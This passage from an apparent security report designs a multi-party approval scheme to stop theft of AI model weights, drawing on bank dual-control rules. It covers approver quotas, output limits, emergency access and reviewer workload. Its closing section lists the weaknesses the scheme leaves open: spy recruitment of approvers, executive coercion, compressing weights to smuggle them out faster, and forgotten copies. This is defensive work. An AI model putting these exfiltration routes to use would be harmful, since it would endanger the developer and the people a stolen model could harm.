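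Named triggers provide only partial protection. A developer might make its emergency accounts work only when an independent monitor confirms that the login system is down. This would stop someone who falsely claims there is an outage, but not someone who causes one, because the monitor would confirm the outage without identifying who caused it.

The better defense is to let one person only stop, isolate or restart systems in an emergency, so that causing an outage does not give an attacker access to the weights. When the approval software can't reach the approvers or verify their signatures, the storage system should refuse new access to the weights. Machines that are already running can continue, so that a broken approval system does not take down the public service.

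Some emergencies will require an action that nobody planned for. Barrett and colleagues suggest that multi-party approval can serve as the emergency route. Two people could together approve a broad session that bypasses the usual code-review software, and neither would have the power to act alone. For access to weights, the second person should also watch the session, because its log may not record everything the first person does.

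An attacker can still use urgency to rush the second person. A caller who sounds like a senior executive may insist that customers are losing money every minute and that there is no time to check the destination. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may be uncomfortable refusing a manager, and that a multi-party system has little value unless people can say no. Drills should therefore include false emergencies in which the correct response is to refuse access to the weights and let the service stay down.

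## A worked authorization scheme for weight access

Banks can limit the damage from a failed control in several ways that an AI developer can't. These differences affect how much a developer should rely on each control it borrows.

### Money and weights as assets

Banks can often freeze stolen money after it has been transferred, but nobody can freeze a stolen copy of a model. A wire transfer is final between the two banks, yet the recipient's bank can still freeze the account if it learns of the fraud in time. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) helps arrange these freezes. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* lists 3,574 incidents within the United States in 2025, with losses of $833 million. Banks froze $507 million of that, or 61%. The share for all payment fraud is probably lower, since IC3 pursues only cases that meet its criteria, and victims may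 not get all the frozen money back.

Insurance covers some of what banks fail to recover. Under NCUA's *Fidelity Bond Coverage*, federally insured credit unions must hold a bond against fraud and dishonesty by their staff and directors. A standard bond for banks, reproduced by the insurance trade site PropertyCasualty360 (2020), covers dishonest employees acting "alone or in collusion with others," so it can pay when dual control has failed. Fidelity bonds typically cover only direct losses of property. If an employee steals $10,000 through a fictitious loan, the insurer pays the $10,000, less the deductible, but not the interest the credit union would have earned. A developer still has its weights after a thief copies them, so a bond on these terms might pay little or nothing. The worst losses could also fall on people harmed by the stolen model.

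Bank rules that apply before money moves carry over best to weight access. Developers can copy the separation of requester and approver, the senior approval for large payments, and the ban on administrators making transactions. These rules matter more for weights than for money because the developer can't recover from a mistake.

Rules that catch thieves afterwards are less useful for model weights than for money, because a copied model leaves no missing balance for reconciliation to find, and a thief needs to copy it only once. A developer should still compare its approvals with its storage records, mainly to find out whether the approval rule has stopped working.

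Payment limits also carry over imperfectly. The nearest equivalent is a limit on the data that can leave a data center. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a 10-gigabyte limit caps theft at 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. But the value of stolen weights, unlike that of stolen cash, isn't proportional to the amount taken. Ten gigabytes might be a useless fragment or a compressed copy of nearly the whole model.

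Bank rules are often written on the assumption that a person starts each transaction. Access to weights is usually requested by a program, so people approve the program once, much as a company might approve a payroll file instead of each salary.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is invented and does not describe any company's practice. The developer in it has 1,000 employees, owns its data centers, and serves a one-terabyte model to the public. The scheme's numbers and time limits are judgments that another developer might reasonably change.

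Twenty people can approve requests. Ten are researchers who judge whether the requester needs the weights ("need approvers"), and ten are security staff who judge whether access would be safe ("security approvers"). Each request needs one approval from each group, which makes collusion harder than if any two of the 20 could approve it.

The requester never counts toward the quorum, and AI agents cannot approve any request. Software picks the approvers from those on duty, excluding the requester's teammates and anyone who reports to the requester or to another approver of the same request. Approvers use a physical key to sign the exact request on a separate device that displays the request's destination and scope. The storage system checks the signatures itself.

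| Action | Approvers | Delay | Expiry | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading weights for inference | None per load; one need and one security approver for each program and group of servers | None per load; one working day for a new program | 90 days | Software checks loads and outbound data continuously |
| Fine-tuning through a restricted interface | One need approver per project | None | Four weeks | Random 5% of jobs |
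| Running arbitrary code with limited output | One need and one security approver | None after approval | One week | Everyone who uses over half their output quota, plus a random sample |
| Copying full weights to a new site | One need approver, one security approver and an executive who manages neither of them nor the requester | Two working days | One copy, within two working days | Every copy |
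| Changing weight-interface code | Two people besides the author, one of them a security approver | One working day | That exact version only | Outside testers attack the whole interface each quarter |
| Changing the approver list | To add: same three as for a full copy. To remove: any one security approver | Two working days to add; none to remove | Membership lapses after six months | Quarterly check of everyone on the list |
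| Emergency access | One on-call engineer to stop, isolate or restart systems; one need and one security approver to read weights, with one of them watching | None | One hour | Every use, by the next working day |

**Inference.** The two approvers check the program, the servers it may run on and the amount of data it may send, rather than individual loads. The one-day delay gives colleagues time to spot a program that might leak weights, and the 90-day expiry helps the developer find servers that nobody uses any more. The continuous review checks that every message leaving an inference server matches an incoming request, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends. Alerts have to be fast. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss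 of quality, which would cut the time needed to smuggle out a model from months to days.

**Fine-tuning.** The interface returns results without revealing the weights, so one approver per project is enough, and a delay would slow research for little benefit. Security staff must first certify that the interface is hard to abuse. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that reads a single weight. A researcher could run it repeatedly until they had the whole model. The four-week expiry lets a project run many jobs under one approval but ends access soon after the work does. Reviewers sample individual jobs because the approver saw only the project's plan.

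**Arbitrary code.** Running arbitrary code also requires a security approver because nobody has checked the code in advance. The approval lasts a week so that researchers don't have to ask before every run. No further delay is necessary because the output limit provides most of the protection. RAND suggests allowing each of 50 researchers a gigabyte of output a month, but it also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year. These limits conflict for a one-terabyte model, since 50 full quotas would come to 600 gigabytes a year and 1% of the weights' size is 10 gigabytes.

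The scheme uses the lower total and allows each researcher at most 50 megabytes a month. Even if the weights could be compressed to a hundredth of their size, a lone researcher would need more than 16 years to take them. A thief who controlled every researcher's account would need about a year, so reviewers should check every researcher who uses an unusual amount.

**Full copies.** Making a full copy needs the most approvals and a delay in which others can object, because a thief who got the copy would have all the weights. Each approval covers one copy and expires quickly so that a thief can't use an old, forgotten one. Full copies are rare enough for someone to review every one.

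A malicious change to the interface code could remove the limits on fine-tuning and running arbitrary code, so two people besides the author must approve each change. A delay of one working day lets other engineers object. Approval applies to one exact version, which stops the author from adding lines afterwards. Outside testers attack the whole interface to find changes that are unsafe only in combination.

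Adding someone to the approver list takes as many approvals as a full copy of the weights, because an accomplice on the list would weaken every later decision. Removal is immediate, because a suspected approver should not keep the power to approve. Carlucci and colleagues found a different asymmetry in developers' public documents, which name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Because a dishonest security approver could abuse fast removal to remove honest colleagues, any removal that would leave fewer than eight people in either group requires a second approval. Membership lapses after six months, to match RAND's SL3 interval for rescreening staff with access to weights.

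**Emergencies.** One engineer can act alone if waiting might cause harm and the action doesn't reveal the weights. This access expires after one hour, which limits how long a thief could exploit a false alarm, and the session is reviewed by the next working day, while the people involved still remember it. Copying the full weights requires the ordinary procedure even in an emergency.

### A full-copy request from start to finish

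Suppose the developer is opening a second data center, and an infrastructure engineer needs to send the model there.

1. On Monday morning, the engineer requests two copies for the new site. The software confirms that the site is on the list of approved destinations and picks the approvers.
2. The need approver opens the expansion plan and enters the destination, number of copies and end date without seeing the request. The plan calls for one copy, so the software reports a mismatch. The engineer explains that the other copy was a spare. The approver refuses it, because the engineer can ask again if the first copy fails.
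3. On Tuesday morning, the engineer submits a new request for one copy, and the need approver signs it.
4. The security approver phones the engineer on a number from the company directory to confirm the request. The approver then checks the new site's hardware, the engineer's recent logins and any other pending copies, and signs.
5. The company's general counsel, who manages none of the three and has no launch deadline to meet, reads the destination on a separate device and signs at 4 p.m.
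6. The software notifies all 20 approvers. Any of them can stop the copy until 4 p.m. on Thursday.
7. On Friday morning, the storage system checks the three signatures and writes one encrypted copy to a set of drives. Only the hardware security module (HSM) at the new site can decrypt it. Two employees carry the drives there, and two others receive them.
8. The new site confirms that the copy is complete, and staff erase the drives. The log custodian checks that the approval, the storage system and the new site all show one copy.
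9. The following week, a reviewer from another team looks at the original evidence and independently decides whether the request should have gone ahead.

The drives follow the SL5 draft standard (Thiergart et al.), which requires encrypted physical media for transfers above the network limit. The developer therefore never has to raise that limit for a legitimate copy, so any attempt to raise it is suspicious.

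The storage system also puts a different hidden mark, called a forensic watermark, in each site's copy of the model. If a copy leaks, the mark may show which site it came from. Brown and colleagues found this method cheap and reasonably robust, though it can't undo a leak.

A thief using the engineer's laptop could submit the request, but the phone call would probably expose the fraud. A more patient thief might change the expansion plan first, so that the need approver would find the expected numbers. The developer should keep the plan in a system where infrastructure engineers can't edit it alone.

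### Reviewer workload

If each request takes a reviewer 10 minutes, 120 requests a week take 20 hours and 1,200 take 200. With 20 approvers, each would spend one hour a week on reviews at the lower volume and 10 at the higher. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles. At the same share, the hypothetical developer would have 52 such employees. The 200 hours of weekly reviews would equal the full-time work of five people, or about a tenth of that staff.

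Restricted interfaces reduce approvers' workload by letting them approve a project or a week of work instead of every job. In the invented example below, 900 weekly jobs belong to 80 projects, each approved once every four weeks. Another 275 runs of arbitrary code come from 75 researchers, who are each approved weekly.

| Type of work | Weekly requests if people approve each job | Weekly requests under the scheme |
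|---|---|---|
| Tests and fine-tuning that fit a restricted interface | 900 | 20 |
| Arbitrary code with limited output | 275 | 75 |
| Interface code, full copies and other changes | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 1,200 | 120 |
| Reviewer-hours at 10 minutes per request | 200 | 20 |

Twenty hours is too low an estimate for this scheme, because most requests need two approvers and some need much more than 10 minutes. If two people each spend 10 minutes on every arbitrary-code request and an hour on each of the 25 rarer ones, the total is about 78 hours, or four hours a week per approver. That is manageable, and approvers would spend most of it on the requests that could do the most damage. Two approvers spending 10 minutes on each of 1,200 requests would need 400 hours.

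The savings depend on how much research fits the restricted interface. RAND warns that many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), require full access to the weights. If half of the 900 jobs still needed individual approval, the weekly total would be 560 requests, or 93 hours at 10 minutes each. The developer may therefore have to rebuild some research tools before introducing the scheme, or researchers will press for exceptions.

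Reviewers could also face more code changes than they can check, especially if AI agents write most of the code. Carlucci and colleagues report that developers' public documents omit several details, including the balance between human review capacity and the volume of code changes. A small interface that rarely changes would help more than a larger pool of reviewers, since each new reviewer is also a potential accomplice.

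### Comparison with SL3 and SL4

The scheme meets or exceeds most of RAND's approval rules. It falls short mainly on SL4's hardware protections, and adding more approvers cannot replace those protections.

| RAND measure | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several approvers, including an executive, for each full copy | SL3 | Exceeds: adds a two-day delay |
| Two approvers for sensitive code | SL3 | Exceeds: the author doesn't count |
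| No standing access for people | SL3 | Meets |
| Security review before sensitive actions | SL3 | Falls short if each fine-tuning job counts as sensitive |
| No third-party service with access to weights | SL3 | Meets, because the developer owns its data centers |
| Two independent layers of security | SL3 | Meets if different administrators run approvals and output limits |
| 24-hour delay for interface code | SL4 | Meets, and weekends don't count |
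| Hardware limit on all output | SL4 | Falls short for the public service |
| Chips that protect weights in use, including from physical attack | SL4 | Falls short with current commercial chips |
| Four independent layers of security | SL4 | Falls short |

The output limit is the hardest to meet. RAND suggests that no more than about 5% of the weights' size should leave a protected system each year, though it says the threshold needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year. At four bytes per token, the system could produce only about 400 tokens a second, while a single group of servers might produce 10,000.

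*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a way to narrow the gap. A less capable model outside the protected system would write the answers customers see, and would send the stronger model only short questions that can be answered in very few bits. This could greatly reduce the output of the protected system, but customers might get worse answers.

RAND also requires each independent layer to hold even if every other layer has failed completely. Approvals and output limits could meet that requirement, but encrypted copies on a drive bypass the output limit. For those copies, the second layer is the HSM at the new site, which must not release the key to unapproved hardware even if all three approvers are corrupt.

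### Attacks the scheme can't stop

A spy agency could recruit all the approvers it needs without telling any of them whom they are helping. RAND points out that recruiters can hide their identity and goals, and invent a story that fits the employee's beliefs. One approver might think they were exposing a dangerous company, while another thought they were helping a legitimate research partner. If software happens to pick both for the same request and neither has reported being approached, the scheme will record the theft as a properly approved request.

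The scheme also offers little protection against the company's leaders. Every approver ultimately works for the chief executive, who could order them to approve a transfer or replace those who refuse. RAND's list of attack methods includes outsiders paying or persuading an organization's executives to provide access. An outside evaluator who receives the access logs directly might discover the transfer, though probably too late to prevent it.

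Other attackers don't need to request access to the weights. An intruder who finds an unknown flaw in an inference server may be able to read the weights from its memory. Another could collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. RAND warns that investing heavily against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

Forgotten copies are a more ordinary danger. A training run saves many versions of a model, and researchers may have made their own copies before the scheme began. A thief who finds one on a poorly protected server can take it without anyone's approval. Before relying on the scheme, the developer has to search its systems for old copies and either delete them or bring them under the same controls.
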